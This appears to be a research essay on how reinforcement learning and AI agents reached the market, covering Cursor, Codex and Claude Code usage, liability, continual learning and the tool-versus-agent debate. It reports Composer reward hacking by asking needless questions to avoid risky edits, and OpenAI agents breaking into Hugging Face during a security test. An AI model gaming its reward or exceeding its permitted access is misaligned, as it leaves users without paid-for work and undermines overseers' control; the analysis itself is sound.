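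In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a question whenever an edit looked risky. Sometimes the user needs such a question, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and do the work, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab had also received a reward of zero when it did nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to show more restraint. The same feature became a loophole in Composer, where customers were paying for completed work.

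Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps Cursor correct the reward. This is convincing for faults users notice quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so training is unlikely to penalise a security flaw that someone discovers six months later. Cursor expects longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished task rather than a single edit.

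### How much users delegate

People who have an agent don't always let it work alone. Claude Code can ask permission before each action or proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving every step in advance and started watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they became experienced.

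Most of this unattended work was brief. The typical turn, from a user's instruction until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. Both durations have probably risen since, as models have improved.

More recent evidence from OpenAI concerns the size of tasks rather than the number of approvals. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, covers Codex users in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of them managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. By May, 80.6% had requested a task that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had requested one that would take more than an hour, according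 to OpenAI.

An eight-hour task is one that would take a person an estimated eight hours, not one that Codex worked on alone for eight hours. Codex might finish it in twenty minutes or stop repeatedly for instructions. A language model made the estimates, using requests from individuals who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that OpenAI advises readers to treat the thresholds as directional.

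The time that agents spend working is easier to measure. By June, the top 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents. That is equivalent to two or three agents working around the clock, and nobody could approve each of their steps. These users are extreme even within OpenAI, but they show how much some skilled people will use agents when they are free.

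Johnston and colleagues also found that in June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal job generated 13 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. Token counts don't measure how many more contracts the legal team finished or how good they were, which an employer would want to know.

The boundary between agent and chatbot is also less clear than the product names suggest. During one week in June 2026, about 60% of Codex's turns used an outside tool, such as a file reader, but so did 22% of ChatGPT's. Some of Codex's growth is therefore ordinary conversation, and some people counted only as ChatGPT users are already using an agent.

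Some companies may give their agents less freedom than they do now. Deutscher reports that Anthropic told investors it was considering requiring people to review and approve certain research tasks that its models now carry out automatically. Anthropic knows the models better than any customer does, so its example suggests that trust in agents need not keep growing with experience.

### Complete jobs and company profits

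A task that would take a person eight hours can be only part of a job. A freelance designer has to understand the client's brief, produce the files, check them and deliver something the client will pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges compared each agent's work with what a professional had delivered and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of the projects.

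That result dates from October 2025 and is a poor guide to the much more capable agents on sale a year later. The test still shows how an agent can sell well yet fail at most complete jobs. If an agent did nine of a project's ten parts well, the client would reject the result and the agent would score zero. But a designer who finished the tenth part by hand might still save most of a day. Programmers can use Composer in this way, keeping the edits they like and correcting the rest. The saving disappears if the faulty part is hard to find or if fixing it means starting again.

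Rijo lists several reasons for caution that Anthropic gives in its prospectus. Its models sometimes make things up, it may change customers' usage limits, and it may withdraw a model on which a customer has built a process. An error can do more harm to a company that has reorganised a department around an agent than to a person who only wants advice. The person can check a doubtful answer or ask another chatbot, but an agent's error can pass through several later steps before anyone sees it.

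Effects on profits have not spread as fast as sales. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show whether agents help more than chatbots. It also measures how many companies report an effect rather than how large the effect is, so a bank that saved $1 million one year and $50 million the next would give the same answer both times.

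A stable 37% is therefore compatible with large gains at a minority of companies. Franzen reports that about 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $10 million in the year to September, and they were probably not all just experimenting. But at most companies, managers cannot yet see a difference from AI in the accounts. Employees may use the time they save to write more software or longer reports, which raises profits only if there is demand for them. Buyers clearly expect agents to be worth the money, but many have not yet confirmed that they are.

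### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

A customer can ignore a chatbot that recommends the wrong hotel, but a personal agent such as a Dot can book that hotel. If the booking is non-refundable, the customer, the hotel and the agent's maker may each have reasons to argue that someone else should pay.

According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and whether the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts will hold. The company added that people may not be able to review an agent's work as fast as the agent produces it. A very serious accident could cost more than the insurance industry can cover.

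The most expensive example so far may be OpenAI's. Its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, and California sued the company that November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

Any comparison between an agent and a tool should include these costs. Suppose an agent saves a company $200 per task compared with a tool, but one task in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $100,000 to fix. The average loss is $100 per task, so the agent is still the better choice. If one task in 400 went wrong, the average loss would be $250 and the tool would be the better choice. To make this calculation, a buyer needs to know how often the agent fails and who is liable, and both are uncertain for new products. A company can reduce the risk by requiring approval for payments and letting the agent do everything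 else alone.

### Why RL cannot take all the credit

RL helped train the models behind these agents, but the agents' sales do not measure how much RL contributed, because the base models also improved and the improvements depend on one another. Rush reports that when Cursor reduced Composer's errors in predicting text during pretraining, the model also did better after RL.

This makes it impossible to credit RL with a fixed share of the revenue. Suppose a product would earn nothing with RL but poor pretraining, $10 million with good pretraining but no RL, and $100 million with both. Without RL the company would lose $90 million in sales, and without good pretraining it would lose all $100 million. The two losses add up to $190 million, which is more than the product earns.

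The software around a model also affects how well an agent works, because it controls which files the model sees, which commands it can run and what happens after an error. Cursor trains Composer inside the same software that customers use, so the two fit together, and a buyer who likes the result can't tell whether the model or the software is responsible.

Price also matters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Claude Code with a leading Anthropic model at its maximum setting cost $4.14. A Cursor engineer told 鲍 that developers liked Composer for its low price and quick replies, especially now that AI bills are straining their budgets. Anthropic has cut costs too. It says Claude Opus 5.5 does the same task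 for about 40% less than Opus 5. RL can lower the cost of a task, for instance by teaching a model to finish in fewer steps, but so can a smaller model or cheaper computing.

Several things changed at once in OpenAI's best month. On 9 July 2026 it released a new model, GPT-5.6, merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop application and launched ChatGPT Work. It had also removed a limit on how much people could use Codex in any five hours. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in a week. Even if RL produced all of the new model's improvement, nobody could separate its effect on use from the effects of a more convenient application and looser limits. Anthropic responded within hours by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, which would have affected both companies' usage figures.

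Falling growth is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models, a strong competing model from OpenAI, Anthropic's data retention terms, and possibly summer. None of these explanations implies that RL had stopped working or that buyers had lost interest in agents.

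Cursor's live test of Composer came closer to isolating the effect of RL because it compared two versions of the same agent in the same product at the same time. Users kept about 2% more of the edits, but Cursor did not report whether they also spent more money.

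## Fundamental limit or competence gap

Cursor can test a new version of its agent on paying customers every five hours, whereas the AI Clinician seems never to have had a trial in patients. Differences like this explain much of why RL reached some markets years before others.

### The cases side by side

| Use | Cheap trials | Measurable success | Live tests | Existing alternative | Cost of one more customer | Competence before RL |
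|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for sale | No customers | None, except in Go |
| Cooling plants | No | Yes | Yes, within limits | Good automatic control | High | Low |
| Video recommendations | Yes | Partly | Yes, within days | Good supervised system | Almost nothing | Moderate, from old records |
| Sepsis treatment | No | Yes, but late | Not so far | Trained doctors | Never sold | Unproven |
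| Walking robots | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Yes, on test robots | Good at Boston Dynamics, poorer at ANYbotics | Low, for the software | None |
| Robots that handle objects | No | Partly | Yes, with people nearby | Human workers | High so far | Moderate, from imitation |
| Coding agents | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Programmers with AI tools | Low | High, from pretraining |
| Office agents | Partly, on copies of software | Partly | Yes | Staff with chatbots | Low, unless the work is peculiar to one company | High, but with less practice |

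No single factor separates the uses that sold from those that didn't. Walking policies began with no competence, but that hardly mattered because thousands of simulated robots could practise at once. Robots that handle objects couldn't practise as easily and had to learn by imitation first. RL worked in cooling plants, but the engineering at each site cost too much for most owners. ENEOS Materials did pay for site-specific engineering, but its alternative was manual control.

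Reinforcement learning spread furthest in video recommendations, walking robots and programming. All three had cheap trials, live tests and a low cost of serving each extra customer.

### Nine obstacles from 2019

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges for real-world RL and expected that a method able to meet all nine would work on many problems. The algorithms of the time were far from meeting all nine. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two algorithms that did very well on standard simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. Both soon failed when the researchers added mild versions of several challenges at once.

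| Challenge | Outcome by late 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records | Standing, for long series of decisions | YouTube could check its policy live, but the AI Clinician's developers could not |
| Learning on the real system from few trials | Mostly avoided | Simulators for robots, pretraining for language models |
| Very many possible actions | Solved | YouTube's system chooses from millions of videos |
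| Safety limits | Partly solved | Fixed limits worked in cooling plants, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Solved for walking, standing for patients | Robots practise under varied physics, but records omit much of what doctors notice |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Avoided in mathematics and programming, standing elsewhere | Software can check a sum but not a holiday plan's charm |
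| Explaining decisions to operators | Standing | YouTube and Spot succeeded without it |
| Deciding fast enough | Solved | A research policy for Spot acts 50 times a second |
| Delays | Solved for short ones, standing for long ones | Simulators can include slow motors, but survival takes 90 days to measure |

Nobody found a single method that solved all nine challenges. Companies mostly chose problems that involved few of them, or changed the problem to remove them. Some challenges also turned out to be easier than they looked. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had pointed out that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a few hundred unrelated ones, and videos are closely related to other videos, as words are to other words.

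Safety has proved harder to solve. Operators avoid violations, so a policy that learns from their records has few examples of what it must not do. The 2019 list of nine challenges omits the cost of installing a system at each additional site, which held back RL in cooling more than several of the listed challenges did.

### Three explanations and their predictions

A fundamental limit would be a property of RL that neither engineering nor computing power can remove. If there is one, RL should keep failing at the same kinds of task even as models and computers improve, and every laboratory should encounter roughly the same failures.

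A competence gap is a shortfall in reliability that shrinks with better models, simulators and data. If this is the obstacle, agents should master tasks roughly in order of difficulty, and buyers should adopt them soon after they become reliable enough to pay for themselves. Old problems might even become solvable without a new algorithm.

If slow adoption is the explanation, the technology already works, and organisations are late in using it because they must first rewrite procedures, connect old software and agree on who is liable. We would then expect agents that do well in careful tests to go unused, except in firms with few such obstacles.

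Walking robots best fit the explanation of a competence gap. ANYbotics adopted RL in the same year that ETH Zurich's researchers published their success with it on rough ground. Language models also fit this explanation. OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five to play a game, and later used it to train InstructGPT, starting from a pretrained model.

Sepsis is the closest case to a fundamental limit, because no algorithm can recover facts that nobody recorded. But the limit applies only to learning from existing records, and a clinical trial would avoid it.

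Slow adoption probably helps explain why other organisations rely on Codex much less than OpenAI's own staff do. But many OpenAI employees write software, which agents do best, so agents' lower competence at other tasks may also explain some of the difference.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thinks slow adoption explains very little. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he calls the idea "cope" and argues, following the researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy at once, so an AI system with the same abilities would too. It could read a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy an AI worker it already trusted. The argument is convincing for an AI that could perfectly substitute for a person, but less so for the agents now on sale, because an immigrant arrives in a country that already has employment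 contracts, references and settled rules on liability for human workers.

Patel also compared the laboratories' revenue with the wages of knowledge workers, which come to tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the revenue at roughly 10,000 times smaller. Anthropic's revenue alone is now running at about $68 billion a year. If wages total $30 trillion, they are about 440 times that. Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit, although both of the other explanations allow for it.

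### What a real limit would look like

Theorists establish limits by working out how the best possible learner would do on the worst possible problem. The 20-step task with 10 actions at each step and a single winning sequence is a problem of this kind. The best possible learner never repeats a failed sequence, and with A actions and H steps it needs on average

(A^H + 1) / 2

tries, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ here, which is still half as many as random guessing needs. A larger network would not help, because each failure reveals only that one sequence was wrong.

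The proof assumes that the learner knows nothing in advance, so that every sequence is equally likely to be the winning one. If the learner already picks the right action with probability q at each step, it needs only (1/q)²⁰ tries on average:

| Chance of the right action at each step | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 10% (no prior knowledge) | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | about 1 million |
| 80% | 87 |
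| 90% | 8 |

Prior knowledge does not help with guessing a random 20-digit password, and no future model will guess one except by extraordinary luck. But people learn ordinary jobs in months or years, so these jobs cannot require 10²⁰ attempts from a learner that starts with what people know. Pretraining gives a model a good part of that knowledge, though much more about Python than about how one company's accounts department handles late invoices.

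### When an agent becomes worth buying

Suppose a task is worth $100 if somebody does it properly. An agent's attempt costs $5, and a failure does $300 of damage. A person with an AI tool nets $40 on the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its expected net value is

100p − 300(1 − p) − 5 = 400p − 305

This exceeds $40 only if p is above 345/400, or 86.25%.

Now suppose the task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. With an error rate of 0.2% per step, the agent succeeds 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 82% of the time and nets about $22, so the buyer keeps the person and the tool. With an error rate of 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time and nets about $57. If all buyers were alike, this small improvement would take the agent from no sales to the whole market.

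Real buyers differ, especially in what a failure costs them. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold moves a long way:

| Cost of a failure | Success rate the agent must exceed | Error rate per step it must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 45% | 0.80% |
| $50 | 63% | 0.46% |
| $300 | 86.25% | 0.15% |
| $3,000 | 98.2% | 0.018% |

This may be one reason agents sold first to programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit before it does harm. A hospital or a bank might need an agent with a fortieth of the error rate.

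The calculation assumes that every error is fatal, but an agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes effectively halves its error rate. Tools also improve, often because they use the same models. If the person with the tool netted $60 instead of $40, the threshold would rise to 91.25%, and the agent with the 0.1% error rate would again be the worse choice.

### Models that do not learn on the job

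Besides reliability, agents may lack the ability to learn on the job. A language model in use is normally a frozen policy, like the thermostat that does all its learning at the factory. It can use the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take in at once, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Patel has argued since June 2025 that this is a huge obstacle to replacing office workers. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel found that models did simple language tasks for his podcast at about 5 out of 10 and did not improve with practice as an employee would. He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes.

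In his December 2025 essay, Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel thought this missed the point. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have other small tasks next week, so building a training pipeline for each one would not be worthwhile. People are valuable partly because they can do such tasks without a separate training pipeline for each.

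Patel also noted that AI companies buy RL environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. This argument is weaker for widely used software, as he partly concedes, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately.

### Tasks that allow endless practice

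Agents can be slow to learn a task even when software can check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asks why agents had improved so slowly at using ordinary websites, where software can easily check whether an order went through. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it from exactly the same starting point. A laboratory can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of websites, but not of a court case, an election or the first five years of a business, where a single attempt may take years to produce a result.

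Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most work the necessary data does not exist yet, so learning more from each example would not help. The internet holds a great deal of writing about how to negotiate or raise money, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Programming is the exception, because the code is the work itself rather than a description of it. Reed also notes that, according to Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct one observed weakness in a leading model.

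If these arguments are right, RL should keep advancing quickly in programming and mathematics, and slowly wherever attempts are rare and results come late. The comparison of cases showed roughly this pattern, with sepsis treatment at the slow end. We would also expect it if the limit were fundamental, at least for RL as companies practise it now.

### The replies

Mowshowitz answers that employers spend far more on training people than Patel allows for. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and for years many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in. Few companies have put comparable effort into preparing an AI system for one job.

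Mowshowitz also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as RL does. Models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. In 2025 he added that agents failed at many tasks, including programming, because they were confused, not because they couldn't learn on the job. This is less true now that agents have improved, and the inability to learn may account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

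Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's December essay that a company's agents could learn as a group. If they need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies doing that job will collect it in a tenth of the time a person would take. They could also build their own practice tasks for any skill they found they lacked. He accepts that this would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars.

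Notes may achieve a good deal without any new training. *When Memories Get Good* proposes that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job. Patel objects that storing everything takes a lot of memory. By his figures, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. The same model's weights had room for only 0.075 bits per token of pretraining data. A model can learn quickly from its context, but this takes far more memory per token than storing information in the weights, which need an enormous number of examples to learn. Summaries take up less memory but can leave out details that matter later.

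### Teaching the weights without erasing them

The alternative is to keep training the model on its own work. This usually causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A common workaround is to freeze the model and train small additional layers, which takes little compute and works for minor adjustments but not for large new skills. In late 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less".

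Patel puts some hope in self-distillation. An agent might work with a customer for a week, and the company would then train the original model to make the same predictions as the version with the whole week in its context. This needs no automatic grader, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the entire job. But Charlie O'Neill, of the model-training company Baseten, described a problem with this kind of method in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion Patel held with three researchers in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill had seen models lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether from ordinary supervised training or from a form of distillation like the one Patel favours. RL updates change the weights less, so the model forgets less but also takes in little new knowledge.

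The three expected companies to approach continual learning gradually, by releasing updated models every week, then every day and eventually every hour. Cursor already does this for Composer, but every customer gets the same updates, so an agent doesn't learn from them how a particular customer's office works.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is more optimistic about forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling it "totally curable" with methods that he and Khurram Javed are developing at their new company, Oak Lab. Sutton agrees with Patel that agents must keep learning after training, since the world is far more complex than any simulator, but he sees forgetting as a defect of current networks, not of RL. His claim remains a forecast until Oak Lab builds the trillion-parameter model it is aiming for, one that never stops learning.

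### The newest measurements

Researchers have recently begun to test learning on the job directly. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) sets 120 professional tasks with five levels each. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These low figures don't prove that the best system failed to learn. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the levels, which is close to the actual result. The system may have learned nothing if the levels were equally hard, or it may have learned roughly enough to offset their growing difficulty.

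The design of *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes it possible to distinguish between these. Agents work through five series of 100 tasks, and after each task they may write or revise reusable instructions for themselves. The benchmark compares their results with those of agents that do every task independently, so any difference comes from experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out one machine-learning project after another, and mentions three other tests of continual learning from 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during the year, but the exam results give little sign that it has been.

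### Patel's change of mind

Patel no longer expects the obstacle to last long. In mid-2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how quickly AI had become able to solve famous mathematics problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Software can check results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, so he expects automated researchers to find better ways of learning.

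In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He remarks that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. However, he now treats the problem as a competence gap that research will close, perhaps soon.

Reed had already given a reason for doubt in May. Automated researchers confined to a data centre would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether one learning method was better than another, and artificial tests can mislead them. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. In reply to a similar objection, Patel says that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would be a fair test of learning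 from little experience, but a video game is scored automatically and can be restarted at any time, unlike the work of an accounts department.

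## What the market record shows about agents

Even if research closes the competence gap, buyers will still have to decide how much to let a capable system do alone. Writers on the future of AI debated that choice long before companies sold language-model agents. We can now compare their arguments with market evidence from the shortage of RL products in the 2010s and the large sales of agents in 2026.

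### Branwen's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will displace tools partly because people are slow. Suppose a trading program needs a person's approval, and the person accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However much engineers speed up the program, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

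speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the person's share of the original time and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. With h = 0.5, the overall speed-up approaches 2 as s grows.

The delay from having a person check a model's work matters more as models get faster. If a model takes 10 minutes to write a report and a person takes another 10 to check it, dropping the check halves the time. If a faster model writes the report in one minute, dropping the check cuts the time from 11 minutes to one. A firm might then drop the check even if more mistakes get through.

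People also make mistakes. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which each player has the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program but still helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

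The argument from speed is strong for trading but weak for slow work. The AI Clinician recommended doses for four-hour blocks, so a doctor who spent five minutes on each recommendation would use about 2% of the time available. The chess example is also limited, because a chess program can see everything relevant on the board, whereas an office worker who checks a report may know things about the client that nobody has written down.

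Branwen adds that buyers want results rather than advice, as a driver wants to reach a destination and accepts good directions only as a substitute. Branwen expects regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once to slow adoption, but still predicts that buyers will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". In 2019 most learned agents were considerably worse than the alternatives, so their absence from the market did not contradict this prediction.

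### Whether an agent can do everything a tool can

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except give advice, in which case it behaves as a tool. The policies open to an agent therefore include every policy open to a tool, and the best policy in a larger set cannot be worse than the best in a smaller one:

max J(π) over agents ≥ max J(π) over tools

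As with the thermostat, J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The inequality is correct, but a buyer gets the policy that training found, which may be far from the best. Branwen acknowledges part of this problem. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it will be used long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

Suppose a tool gives advice worth $60 on every task. Acting directly would be worth $100 on half of the tasks and do $200 of damage on the other half. A perfect agent would act on the first half, give advice on the rest and earn an average of $80. An agent that classifies tasks correctly only 80% of the time would average $50, less than the tool. It would have to be right about 87% of the time to overtake the tool.

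The proof also assumes that J measures what the buyer wants. Every extra action gives a policy another possible way to hack its reward, as Cursor's Composer did by asking needless questions. The best-scoring policy in the larger set may therefore serve the buyer worse. The freedom to act can also cost money even if the agent never uses it. A bank, for example, has to secure every account that the agent could empty.

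The inequality also leaves out the person who uses the tool. An agent competes with the person and the tool together, and the person can call a colleague or take legal responsibility for a decision. An agent that can ask people for help and approval can, in principle, do what a person with a tool does. The proof therefore best supports an arrangement like Claude Code's, in which the user chooses how much the agent may do without permission. It does not support the idea that an agent needs broad, long-term goals.

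Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to look at, which data to learn from and how long to think is a kind of action. In Go, for example, strong players avoid hopeless chases across the board, known as ladders. A network trained only on their games may respond badly to a ladder because it has never seen one, while a program that practises against itself will meet ladders and learn from them.

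Language models improved after developers added RL, which supports this argument, although Barak would reply that most of their intelligence still comes from prediction. But a model can practise during training and then only answer questions, as the original ChatGPT did. The benefits of practice are therefore a reason to train both tools and agents with RL.

### Drexler's case for services

Drexler argues that the jobs people pay for, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, don't each require every possible skill, so developers can build a separate system for each. When customers want something new, developers can build another service, and they can increasingly automate the work of building it. A large enough collection of services could do anything a single general agent could. Drexler concludes that people have little practical reason to build an open-ended agent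 that modifies itself, which would be harder to make and riskier to use.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Drexler defines "comprehensive" services as a collection as capable as any general AI, so nobody can refute him by naming a task that the collection cannot do. A critic has to argue that such a collection is impossible, or that it would work worse or cost more than a single agent.

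Drexler wrote in 2019 that deep RL had made startling advances in games, walking and the design of neural networks, and he regarded it as a way to build and improve services. But he doubted that developers would train one undifferentiated system by RL to do everything. A self-driving car, for instance, needs to predict that a child may run after a ball. Children do this far more often in playgrounds than on roads, so the car would do better with a model of human behaviour that had learned from many settings.

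Drexler therefore never predicted that RL would fail, so neither the shortage of RL products in 2019 nor RL's later success is evidence for or against his view.

Drexler also agrees with Branwen about fast decisions, and expects competition in missile defence and financial trading to push people to give AI systems direct control. But in strategy, the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them with little delay. People can even plan fast responses in advance. American planners, for example, have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for immediate retaliation. For these reasons, Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

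Branwen and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. Branwen's reading list describes Drexler as arguing that "narrow-domain tool AI" will win economically, but Drexler's services include agents. A coding agent that fixes a bug and then stops fits both views. Branwen expects the pressure for more autonomy to continue, so only Branwen's view would fit an agent that decides what a company should make for the next ten years. Drexler is less definite about where the boundary between these cases lies. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions his recent work leaves underexplored.

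### Objections from Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything, but he thinks such a system will outperform the services once it exists.

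One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To comment on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Different jobs also use many of the same mental abilities, so building these into one system may be more efficient than training each service separately.

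Language models have largely proved Ngo right about shared abilities, since the same model can translate, write programs and summarise reports. Drexler accepted in 2023 that such models had weakened his claim that general agents would be needlessly complex. He also accepted that they might be easier to build than he had thought.

But a model can have general abilities without having an open-ended goal. A company can give the same model a thousand separate jobs and end each one when the work is finished. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI has kept moving in the direction he described, with systems made of many components and "agentic" software that organises work on particular tasks. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of services.

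Ngo also expects competition to remove people from decisions about strategy. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company no longer needs the executive. It might then combine the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. A similar problem could arise inside a collection of services, because a service coordinating the others on a long project might have to plan over months or years, and would then no longer be clearly bounded.

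Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought people would probably keep making nearly all important decisions for a long time. He argued that an executive could leave most of the thinking to an AI adviser and only check that its proposals made sense, which would not slow the company much. Ngo replied that the adviser would then be the real chief executive, and the person would be more like a board of directors. Who is really running the company may depend on how often the person rejects a proposal and whether those rejections help the company.

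On the design of AI systems, Shah's view was closer to Ngo's. In a discussion of his summary of Drexler's report, Shah predicted that developers would build modular systems first and gradually replace them with integrated ones as they got more data and computing power. In machine learning, a system trained as a whole has often beaten one that engineers assembled from separate parts.

Shah also distinguishes being an agent from pursuing a goal. A robot that imitates an operator acts without approval, but it may have no aim beyond doing what the operator would have done. Even RL may produce a policy that repeats what worked in training without searching for new ways to reach a goal. If the policy does pursue a goal, training may have given it one that covers only the current episode. A laboratory would have to run the whole job many times to train an AI chief executive by ordinary RL.

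This separation may not be complete. To imitate an ambitious person in an unfamiliar situation, a system may have to work out what would serve that person's ambitions, which is much the same reasoning a goal-directed agent would use. Still, the distinction matters when interpreting sales, because buyers can see that a product acts without approval, but its sales are not evidence of whether it pursues long-term goals.

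### From few RL products to weak agents

The sceptical argument that grew out of the 2010s has three premises: RL products are a fair stand-in for AI agents, competitive agents would already have been widely used, and few RL products were in use. If all three are true, agents are not competitive with tools.

The products of the late 2010s are a good test of the premise that RL can stand in for agents:

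| | Tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| With RL | Few (Salesforce chose another model over its top-scoring RL summariser, and the AI Clinician remained a research project) | Few (Google recommended videos and cooled its data centres) |
| Without RL | Many (image classifiers, Google Maps) | Many (PID controllers, trading programs) |

Products trained with RL were rare, whether they gave advice or took actions, while products of both kinds built without RL were common. The obstacle therefore seems to have been RL rather than agency.

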